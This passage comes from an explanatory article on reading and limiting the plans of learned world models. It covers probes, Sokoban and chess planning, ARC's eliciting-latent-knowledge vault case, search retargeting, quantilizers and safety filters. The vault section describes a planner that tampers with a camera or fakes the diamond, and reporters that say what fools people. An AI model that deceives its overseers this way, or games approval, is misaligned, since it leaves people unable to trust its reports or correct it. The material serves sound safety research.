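In one two-room example, the re-encoded frames matched the actual ones throughout. The imagined frames were accurate for the first block of actions, but then showed the agent stuck against the dividing wall while the real agent went through the doorway. The real agent finished 15.5 pixels from the target, just inside the 16-pixel limit. Bansal and colleagues attribute such failures to a smooth predictor crossing walls it should not, but here the predicted agent stopped where the real one got through. A person who rejected the plan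 because of the imagined frames would have rejected a plan that worked.

The comparison also cannot check a plan in advance, because the actual frames exist only after the agent has acted. Past comparisons can show how far ahead the imagined frames are usually reliable. In a Push-T example, the squared difference between predicted and actual latent states grew steadily, from 0.009 after the first block of actions to 0.074 after the fifth. The growing error is a reason to trust the early part of a plan more, but it does not show whether a particular new prediction is right.

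Bansal and colleagues' most useful finding from their rollouts came from predicted distances and required no images. An early version of LePlanner succeeded in 88 per cent of Push-T trials when it executed whole plans, but in only 52 per cent when it replanned after every block of actions, although frequent replanning normally helps. They plotted the predicted distance to the goal after each of the plan's five blocks and found that, even when the goal was one block away, the plan came closest to it only at the fifth block.

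Training had scored only the distance at the end of the plan. A plan for a goal one block away therefore got the same score whether its distances were 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023 and 0.014 or stayed at about 0.014 from the start. Each replanning moved the deadline back, so the agent kept approaching the goal without arriving. Bansal and colleagues changed the training to score the distance at the moment the goal had appeared in the recording. Success with frequent replanning rose to 94 per cent, which confirmed the cause seen in the rollout.

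### What the encoder leaves out

LeWorldModel's latent states are sometimes less readable than in the two-room task. Strohm and colleagues built SLIM, a simulated pushing benchmark with several small objects in each scene. A LeWorldModel that solved 98 per cent of Push-T trials succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. In a scene 512 pixels wide, a probe for the pusher's position was off by 163 pixels on average, compared with about 165 for always guessing the average position. The probes could not recover the objects' positions either.

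Strohm and colleagues trace the problem to how little of the picture responds to actions. Under random actions, 0.37 per cent of the SLIM frame changes between consecutive predictions, compared with 0.64 per cent on Push-T. The pusher rarely hits anything, so an encoder that ignores the moving bodies loses little prediction accuracy. LeWorldModel's second training term spreads the latent states out, but it doesn't determine which differences between images they preserve.

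Further experiments support this explanation. Doubling the radius of the objects made them more visible but hardly changed how much of the frame changed, and the original model still failed all 400 trials. With lighter objects and a larger, faster pusher, the share of the frame that changed rose to 1.65 per cent, and the same kind of model succeeded in 53 per cent of trials.

On the original scenes, adding an inverse-dynamics loss improved the model. During training, a small extra network predicts each action from the latent states before and after it, and the gradient from this loss trains the encoder to keep information that reveals the action. The probe's error for the pusher fell to 8.5 pixels, and average success rose to 35 per cent, most of it on moving the pusher to a zone. The same extra network brought no improvement when the actions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the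 images.

On SLIM, the planner also needed the information that a person needed to read the plan, so an engineer would notice the missing pusher because the robot failed. A more worrying case is an encoder that keeps what the planner needs but drops something that matters only to the inspector, as models trained for value equivalence may do. The JEPA design lets the encoder ignore detail that is hard to predict, such as whether a child will run into the road, but an inspector would want to know that the child is there.

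The inverse-dynamics loss would not necessarily preserve information about the child either, because it only requires that the agent's own actions can be inferred from the latent states. Strohm and colleagues cite earlier research that used such losses to keep what an agent controls and discard independent changes around it. The paper reports that in experiments on SLIM, the loss also made the objects' positions readable, but this may not hold for a bystander whom the robot never touches.

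### When latent states match the true variables

A mathematical guarantee would be more useful to an inspector than a series of successful probes. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove one for a restricted class of worlds. LeJEPA is the training method that LeWorldModel's spreading term comes from. It brings the latent states of related images, such as successive video frames, close together while keeping the overall distribution of latent states bell-shaped.

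Let z be the list of N true variables that describe a scene, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. The camera turns z into an image and the encoder turns the image into a latent state, h(z). The theorem assumes that the true variables are independent, that each has a standard normal distribution, and that they change from one image to the next according to:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh normal noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar successive states are. Training minimises the average squared distance between successive latent states, provided that the latent states also have a standard normal distribution:

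L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²

Klindt and colleagues prove that L(h) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality if and only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An encoder that minimizes L therefore recovers the true variables, apart from the orientation of the axes.

The proof splits each latent number into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, whose shares of the variance are w₁, w₂, w₃, …. The correlation between its successive values is then:

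w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ is less than 1, every nonlinear part lowers the correlation. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one has 0.81. Each feature adds 2 minus twice its correlation to the loss, which is 0.2 for the linear feature and 0.38 for the quadratic one, so the loss is lowest when only the linear part remains.

If the theorem applies, each true variable is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, so a linear probe can read it exactly. Finding the weights still requires some labelled examples, because the theorem does not determine which rotation the encoder has learned.

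Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error when it comes close:

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is the excess loss, and ε measures how far the latent numbers are from being uncorrelated and each having a variance of 1. If ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, then D is 0.1 and the total squared error is at most 0.11. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but assumed some standard results.

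Klindt and colleagues prove that, among all worlds in which the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only those with normally distributed variables have the linear guarantee. In artificial data that met the assumptions, with up to 2,048 variables, linear functions of the latent state explained over 99.9 per cent of the variation in the true variables.

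They also tested images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a normal distribution, the true angles together explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in the latent state. For recordings of the arm carrying out a trained policy, they report that this figure never exceeded 50 per cent. They also used a linear probe to predict the angles from the latent state. When the model was trained on pairs of frames eight steps apart, the probe explained 80 per cent of the variation in one angle and 78 per cent in the other. With neighbouring frames, it explained 71 per cent for one joint and nothing for the other.

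The recordings violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which violation was responsible. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through something close to random exploration. This could be hard to combine with useful work, because robots pursuing goals spend most of their time in a small part of the possible states.

The theorem also assumes that the latent state has as many numbers as there are true variables. In a test with eight true variables and a smaller latent state, the encoder preserved as many dimensions as the latent state could hold and recovered the rest poorly. Which dimensions it preserves is an open question. The theorem covers only the encoder, so the world model can still predict the wrong state after several actions.

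The guarantee has another limit. If two different states of the world produce the same image, no amount of training will let an encoder distinguish them from that image alone.

### The vault and the misleading camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a planner that would exploit this ambiguity. The planner operates a complicated vault that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the planner searches for the actions with the best predicted rating.

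Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video would look fine and accurately match what the camera would show. Even a perfect decoder would reproduce this misleading view from the prediction. A planner that aims at a goal image has the same weakness, because holding a photograph of the goal in front of the camera could reduce the predicted distance to the goal image to almost zero.

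To predict the video correctly, the model has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. In planners like DINO-WM, the reporter might have to read the world model's hidden layers, because the predicted latent state may describe only what the camera will show.

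The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations that people can judge correctly, in the hope that it will also be right in harder ones. Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts what the model has calculated about the diamond into an answer, while the human simulator predicts what a person who saw the video would conclude. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, but disagree when a plan would fool people. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

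A probe is a simple reporter that learns from labels. On SLIM, the labels came from the simulator, which records the pusher's position regardless of what the image shows, so the probe had no human errors to imitate. Outside a simulator, the labels often come from people looking at the same camera images, and a probe could learn to predict what those people would conclude rather than the actual state.

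Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works no matter how the model represents the world. One proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a plausible case in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the strategy. For simplicity, they assume that both the model and the people reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities. The table gives their main proposals.

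| Proposal | Reason for hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and labels the results | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter simulates a very careful person, and still misses tricks beyond human understanding |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can then label harder cases | Training may give the model knowledge far more cheaply than people can acquire it, even with help |
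| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | They then reason with the best available knowledge | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than simulating a person | If the model is large enough, translation is more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse the model's own calculations | Simulating a person may be cheap for the training questions |
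| Penalise reporters that wait for the final video prediction | The model calculates the theft before it calculates the video | What people will believe may be settled before what will happen |
| Penalise reporters that would work with many different models | A translator depends on the details of one model | A human simulator can check for the expected model and give nonsense answers for any other |
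| Penalise inconsistent answers across situations | Simulated beliefs may clash between similar cases | The reporter may learn to produce answers that pass the checks |

In the counterexample about waiting for the video, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point, he may or may not steal it, but people are already certain to think it is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to say "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is.

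These counterexamples show that a bad reporter is possible, but not that training would usually produce one. Christiano and colleagues consider some of the rejected ideas promising. They could not rule out a set of training questions on which translation would be much faster than simulating a person, and they say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

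One of the objections disappears in the case that Klindt and colleagues' theorem describes, where the latent state is a rotation of the true variables. The direct translator then needs only a single matrix, however large the rest of the model is. But this case requires the images to reveal the true state, and a tampered camera prevents that. Independent sensors could distinguish some states that look the same on one camera. Christiano and colleagues recommend them but do not want to rely on them, because a capable planner might find a way to fool them all.

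Later work has turned to narrower questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, notes that people still usually find out what a network has encoded through some version of asking it. Posts listed under *eliciting latent knowledge* on the forum LessWrong include Leon Lang's (2024) on training AI systems with feedback from people who see only part of what happens, and David Matolcsi's (2025) on obstacles to ARC's attempts to estimate very low probabilities. No published method is known to produce a direct translator in every case that Christiano and colleagues consider.

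## Reading plans that a network makes internally

An inspector can decode a rollout only if the agent computes one. An amortised policy like LeCun's Mode-1 does not, because it skips the slow search that produced its training data. But a network built without a planner may learn to plan in its hidden layers if planning earns more reward. With either kind, an inspector first has to establish whether the network plans at all, and then find where it stores its plans.

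### A Sokoban agent without a world model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a network to earn reward without giving it a model of the environment. The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 grid and updates them three times before each move. These updates are called ticks.

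DRC agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban, and they solve more levels when given extra time before the first move. Both facts suggest planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those sequences when it acts.

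The researchers guessed that two concepts would be useful for planning on a grid. For each square, one concept gives the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels come from what happens in the rest of the game, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended.

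For each value k, a linear probe learns a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and combines it with the 32 numbers g that a layer stores for the square:

score for k = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the value with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, too few to compute a route by itself. After training on 3,000 games, the probes did far better on 1,000 new games than similar probes that were given only the board. Also giving the probes the numbers for neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

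The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, trace routes from boxes to targets. The routes form over several ticks, some growing forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often at the same time. In one level, the first route would have pushed a box into a corridor, blocking the player's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that kept the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

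When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan predicted its behaviour more accurately as the 15 extra ticks passed. An early reading can therefore show a route the agent will soon abandon. Later readings still often had small faults, such as a missing arrow.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights to the network's memory:

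g′ = g + wₖ

Adding the vector wₖ raises the score for k by the squared length of wₖ. The test levels had a short and a long route to the same result, and the agent normally took the short one. At every step, the intervention added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. It also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

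Each test used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. One test changed the player's route and the other changed the route of a box. As a control, the researchers used vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes.

| Layer | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
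|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the player's route in layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest evidence comes from the box test in layer 3, where the trained vectors usually worked and the random ones almost always failed. After successful interventions, the decoded arrows also showed the new route, which suggests that the vectors changed the plan and not just the next move.

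### How the network builds a route

A second group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), found the plan without using probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they examined another DRC network, trained on 10 by 10 boards. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high value at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. They could not interpret 21 of the other channels.

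The network builds a route by passing activity between neighbouring squares. If a box has to move five squares to the right, the network first activates the "right" channel at the box and next to the target. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the route from both ends until the two parts meet. Other kernels let the route turn a corner. Walls put negative values in the channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along the route, erasing a path that leads to a dead end. When a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

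The network usually picks the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, not because it compares their lengths. If each end grows by one square per round, a route of five pushes is complete after three rounds and a route of nine after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The training reward, by contrast, subtracted 0.1 for every step. The network therefore learned a preference that usually agrees with its reward but works differently, and an inspector would be unlikely to discover this from its ordinary play.

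To test their labels, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels could explain only some of the difference.

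Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a chosen alternative action in 10,000 recorded situations. For box movement, editing the channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases, and using probe vectors succeeded in 82.5 per cent. For the player's own movement, the success rates were 53.2 per cent with channels and 20.7 per cent with probe vectors. Both are low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The researchers also attribute the gap between the methods to the probe giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Such a probe can still be used to predict the plan, but changing the plan requires editing the channels that produce it.

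### A chess network trained on search

Unlike the Sokoban agents, which learned from reward, the chess network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier model, which makes it a case of amortised search. The network is a version of the one in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the network alone. It chooses a move in a single pass and is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

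They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker one did not. They then looked for traces of the solution's third move, counting both sides' moves, while the network was choosing the first. Their main method was activation patching. They changed a small detail of the position, such as one piece, so that a different move became best. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations must have held information that it needed.

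The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square, replacing the activations of the most important remaining square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

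The network is a transformer, in which components called attention heads move information between squares. In one head, a single connection often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

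Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that favour look-ahead, namely hard positions with one best line, many of which involve a sacrifice. They did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network considers several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

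Look-ahead may find the right line without determining the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden, and concluded that learned priors override it. Someone who reads the correct line in this network's activations could therefore still mispredict its move.

Reading the plan was unusually easy in both games because the networks' internal layouts match the board, the rules are known, and the researchers could list in advance what a useful plan would contain. A house has no agreed grid of squares, and researchers studying a robot there would have no short list of things to probe for. The networks are also small by current standards; the chess network has 109 million parameters. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and preliminary results from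 a small Pac-Man game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### The proposal to retarget the search

If a network contains a search, people might be able to change what it searches for. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the AI's internal concept for the goal people want it to have, finding its internal search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. He argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. People would still have to choose the right goal.

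The proposal to replace the target of a network's search requires a search process that can work with a new goal, a target that can be separated from the rest of the search, and an internal concept to use as the new target. A planner like DINO-WM meets the first two conditions by design, since its goal image is a separate input. For a network that learned to plan by itself, experiments have to show that each of the three conditions holds.

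The Sokoban networks contain a search that works in unfamiliar layouts. Bush and colleagues' agent still formed plans when levels had five or six boxes instead of four, when a new wall blocked the obvious route, and even when the player was missing and no move was possible. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network to solve a 40 by 40 level by strengthening the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4. But all these plans connect boxes to targets. The kernels that extend a route encode where a push moves a box, which would be useful for any destination, while the kernels that start a route respond to the appearance of boxes, targets and the player.

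Commenters on Wentworth's post expected this kind of specialisation to be a serious obstacle. One argued that an efficient system would consider only a few plans, so most of its intelligence would lie in how it generates plans, and changing its final goal might not change that process. Another said that the chess engine Stockfish's shortcuts for judging who is winning would not help it if it were asked to keep as many pawns as possible.

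Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which can guide a search to any destination. He also expects a capable system to call its search repeatedly on subproblems, so people would replace only the outermost goal and let the system keep setting its own subgoals. The first commenter accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected search to play a minor role in real systems. The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to search, but not which kind of search a network with many goals would learn, because the Sokoban network's goal never changed during training.

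### Attempts to change the target

The Sokoban interventions changed the route to a goal, but the box still ended up on a target. *Searching for Goals* calls retargeting infeasible in that environment and instead tries it in Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that learned from reward over a billion steps.

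Probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted its likely next goal, but so did probes given only information from the game, because an agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the next sensible step obvious. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the activations had worked in Sokoban, but here it did not make the agent pursue other goals.

A second method further trained a copy of the agent with a different reward, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. But each new goal requires training another copy, so the method does not redirect an existing search to a goal the operator chooses. *Searching for Goals* interprets the changed weights as strengthening immediate reactions, and finds no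 sign of long-term reasoning that could be retargeted.

Changing a target was easier in a maze game where the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, placed the four objects in separate arms of a maze without locks. The agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key in 94 per cent and could still navigate the maze.

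In this network, strongly negative activations mark areas the agent has yet to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those of a later stage of the game. The method works less well for other targets: the best setting in the same layer for the red key reached only 52 per cent, and the researchers could not tell in advance which constant would select which object. They could also make the agent avoid chosen areas, whatever those areas contained, by setting the activations there to zero, but this does not give the agent a new kind of object to seek.

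An earlier study of a similar maze with only one goal found separate channels for that goal. With several goals, the network used the same channels for all of them, with a different strength of activity for each. An operator looking for a single adjustable "goal" inside a more complex agent may therefore not find one. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) treats finding whatever sets the target of a search as a separate research problem from deciding what the target should be and how the agent encodes it.

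### A concept to aim at

In these games, researchers could identify the relevant objects, such as a box or a green key. Wentworth wants to aim a search at something like "what the user intends", which he thinks an AI is more likely to represent in a usable form than "human values". He says people may have to write the target in the AI's internal language instead of finding it already represented there. The games don't require a network to represent anyone's intentions, so these networks can't be used to test this kind of targeting. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents built on language models may be more suitable, because training on large amounts of text may have taught them about any goal an operator would want to set.

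An operator would also have to tell "what the user intends" apart from what the user would approve of after seeing the result, which is as hard as telling the direct translator from the human simulator in the vault example. A search aimed at the user's approval could look for ways to mislead the user. Wentworth accepts that the proposal is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects people would have to retarget a system repeatedly during training, before its search is fully formed, because otherwise a capable system with the wrong goal might exist before anyone tried to correct it.

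## Limiting what the planner may do

People who cannot fully read a plan may still be able to rule out some plans. An engineer can add limits to the planner's objective, restrict its search, or install a separate check that overrides the planner's chosen action. All three methods depend on predictions, so they can fail when the world model is wrong.

### Penalties and constraints

Suppose a robot has two plans for clearing a table, and its planner chooses the one with the lower score. The safe plan scores 10. The other scores 4 but breaks a glass. If the engineer adds a penalty of 5 for a broken glass, the unsafe plan's total is 9 and the planner still chooses it. A penalty of 7 raises the total to 11, so the planner chooses the safe plan. A hard constraint removes every plan whose rollout contains a broken glass, so the planner chooses the safe plan however low the other plan scores.

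A penalty is as strict as a constraint only if it outweighs anything the planner could gain from an unsafe plan. A penalty large enough for one task may be too small for the next. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, so its terms work as penalties. With a constraint, the search may find no plan that satisfies it. The robot then needs a fallback action, and stopping is not always safe.

Neither method helps if the world model fails to predict that the glass will fall. The unsafe plan then has a predicted cost of 4 and no predicted violation, so the planner chooses it with either method, however large the penalty. The same happens if the glass falls after the rollout ends.

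Penalising a violation during training may not prevent it, even when the model has seen the violation many times. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a simulated robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but lost reward if one fell over. The researchers tried many weightings of the reward terms, but the resulting DreamerV3 policy still knocked over a red block in 36 per cent of 50 trials, because it had learned that the reward for lifting the green block outweighed the penalty.

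### Searching more cautiously

Another approach is to make the planner distrust predictions about unfamiliar plans. Let C(a) be the true cost of plan a and Ĉ(a) its predicted cost. Suppose the engineer also has an error bound U(a), so that the true and predicted costs never differ by more than U(a). The planner then minimises Ĉ(a) + U(a). If it chooses a*, the following holds for every other plan a it considered:

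C(a*) ≤ Ĉ(a*) + U(a*) ≤ Ĉ(a) + U(a) ≤ C(a) + 2U(a)

The first step uses the error bound for the chosen plan, the second holds because the planner chose the lowest total, and the third uses the error bound for the other plan. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted cost of 6 and an error bound of 1, and an unfamiliar plan has a predicted cost of 3 and an error bound of 8. The totals are 7 and 11, so the planner takes the familiar plan, whose true cost cannot exceed 7. The drawback is that the unfamiliar plan's true cost might have been 3.

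The guarantee requires U to be valid for every plan the search can reach. In practice, engineers estimate uncertainty, often by training several networks on the same recordings and measuring how much their predictions differ. Pham and Bera cite MOPO, a 2020 method that penalises uncertain rollouts, as an example of this approach. Differences between predictions won't reveal a mistake that all the networks have learned.

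Their own planner, Latent Energy Action Planning (LEAP), adds a second test of the goal instead. They give an example from Push-T in which CEM found a plan with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's actions. Its largest action was 2.32 times the size of the expert's largest. LEAP therefore minimises:

E(a) = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖² + 10 × E_terminal(a)

The first term is the usual latent distance to the goal. The second uses the decoder, which turns a predicted state into numbers describing the scene, and averages the squared differences between the numbers for the last two predicted states and those for the goal. Neither term can be negative, so a low total means both are low. After the search, LEAP clips the actions to the permitted range and scores the plans again.

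The second term raised average success over four tasks from 91.0 to 96.5 per cent with the same search and starting points. Changing its weight had an erratic effect on the two-jointed arm, where success was 86 per cent at a weight of 0, 68 at weights of 1 and 3, and 92 at 10. LEAP also needs a numerical description of the goal, which may not exist outside a simulator. Its clipping guarantees that actions stay within the permitted range, but Pham and Bera say that neither the clipping nor the second term certifies that a plan resembles the training data.

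Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) limits how hard the agent searches. The engineer first chooses a base distribution γ, a way of generating plans that rarely does harm, such as imitating people. The quantilizer ranks these plans by predicted cost and picks at random from the cheapest fraction q:

P(a) = γ(a)/q if a is among the cheapest fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. It follows that, for any harm h that cannot be negative:

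expected h under the quantilizer ≤ (expected h under γ)/q

The bound holds even if nobody can measure h or the predicted cost is badly wrong. The earlier example illustrates its drawback. In that example, the world model is exact for 999 plans in every 1,000, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 10, and predicts a cost of 0 for the remaining plan, whose true cost is 8.

| Fraction of plans kept (q) | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average true cost |
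|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 5.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.57 |
| 4% | 2.5% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 8.00 |

Moderate selection gives most of the benefit, but extreme selection finds only flawed plans, so an engineer who does not know how common flawed plans are cannot tell which value of q is best. The method also misses any plan that the base distribution γ would almost never produce, however good. The bound weakens if the agent quantilizes one decision after another. With q = 0.1, a sequence of three decisions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under γ.

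The first round of the cross-entropy method (CEM) is close to quantilizing. If an agent sampled 300 plans and executed one of the best 30 at random, any plan's chance of being executed would be at most ten times its chance of being drawn in a single sample. In later rounds, CEM samples around the best plans from the previous round, so this bound no longer applies.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

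A constraint on predicted states can act too late. Long before a cart falls off the edge of a table, it may already be moving too fast to stop in time. A safety filter therefore has to recognise two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the failure has happened. The unsafe set also includes every state from which the agent will fail whatever it does next. All other states are safe, meaning that the agent still has at least one way to avoid failure.

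Control engineers compute these sets with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is a failure. The safety value of a state, V(s), is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f gives the next state. A higher V is better, unlike a cost, and a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. The formula uses a minimum because a later recovery does not undo a failure. In an ordinary sum of rewards, good states before and after a failure could offset it.

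Suppose the margin is the cart's distance from the edge, and the cart can reduce its speed by 1 in each step before it moves. At speed 3, it can brake to a stop by rolling 2 units and then 1, so its safety value V is its distance minus 3. At a distance of 2, the cart is still on the table, but V is −1 and the cart will go over the edge even if it brakes as hard as it can.

A filter checks the value, V, of the state each proposed action would lead to. Suppose the cart is at distance 5 and speed 3, and the planner proposes keeping that speed. The cart would move to distance 2, where V is −1 at that speed. The filter replaces the action with braking, which takes the cart to distance 3 at speed 2. The cart then needs 1 more unit to stop, so V is 2. The filter doesn't use the planner's goal, so it can check actions from a planner, a policy or a person with a joystick.

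A control barrier function offers another way to build a filter. It is a function h that is positive in safe states, and the filter accepts an action only if:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α) h(s)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1. If α = 0.2 and the current state has h = 10, the next state must have an h of at least 8, so the agent can approach the boundary only gradually. If every safe state has an action that meets this condition, the agent never has to cross into the unsafe region. The difficulty is finding a function h for which such an action always exists.

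When a learned model supplies the next state, the filter also has to allow for prediction error. If the error can change h by at most e, the filter must require the predicted value of h to be at least (1 − α)h(s) + e. Increasing e makes the filter reject more harmless actions, but setting it too low removes the guarantee. The same tradeoff applies to reachability analysis in a learned model.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

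For a cart on a table, an engineer can write down both the motion and the margin. Nobody has a usable formula for when sweets will spill from a bag. Nakamura and colleagues compute the filter in the latent space of a world model instead, in four steps:

1. They train a world model on recordings that include successes, random movements and failures.
2. People or a simulator label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) for each latent state z.
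3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learns the safety value V(z) and a fallback policy that keeps it as high as possible. It practises only in the world model's rollouts.
4. At run time, the world model predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If its safety value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action, and otherwise it follows the fallback policy.

An exact solution is impossible because the latent state has hundreds of dimensions or more. The algorithm approximates it with this rule, where z′ is the predicted next state:

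V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

The discount γ is slightly below 1, which makes repeated updates converge to a single answer. In their first test, Nakamura and colleagues start each practice run from a real recorded image and stop it after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

That test used a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known solution. The filter, which received only images and the car's heading, wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where a perfect controller would succeed. A version trained on the true state and motion did so from 246.

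The effect of missing data depended on what was missing. When the recordings contained no right turns, the filter classed a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. This mistake makes the car overcautious. A model trained without examples of a hazard can instead treat unsafe states as safe.

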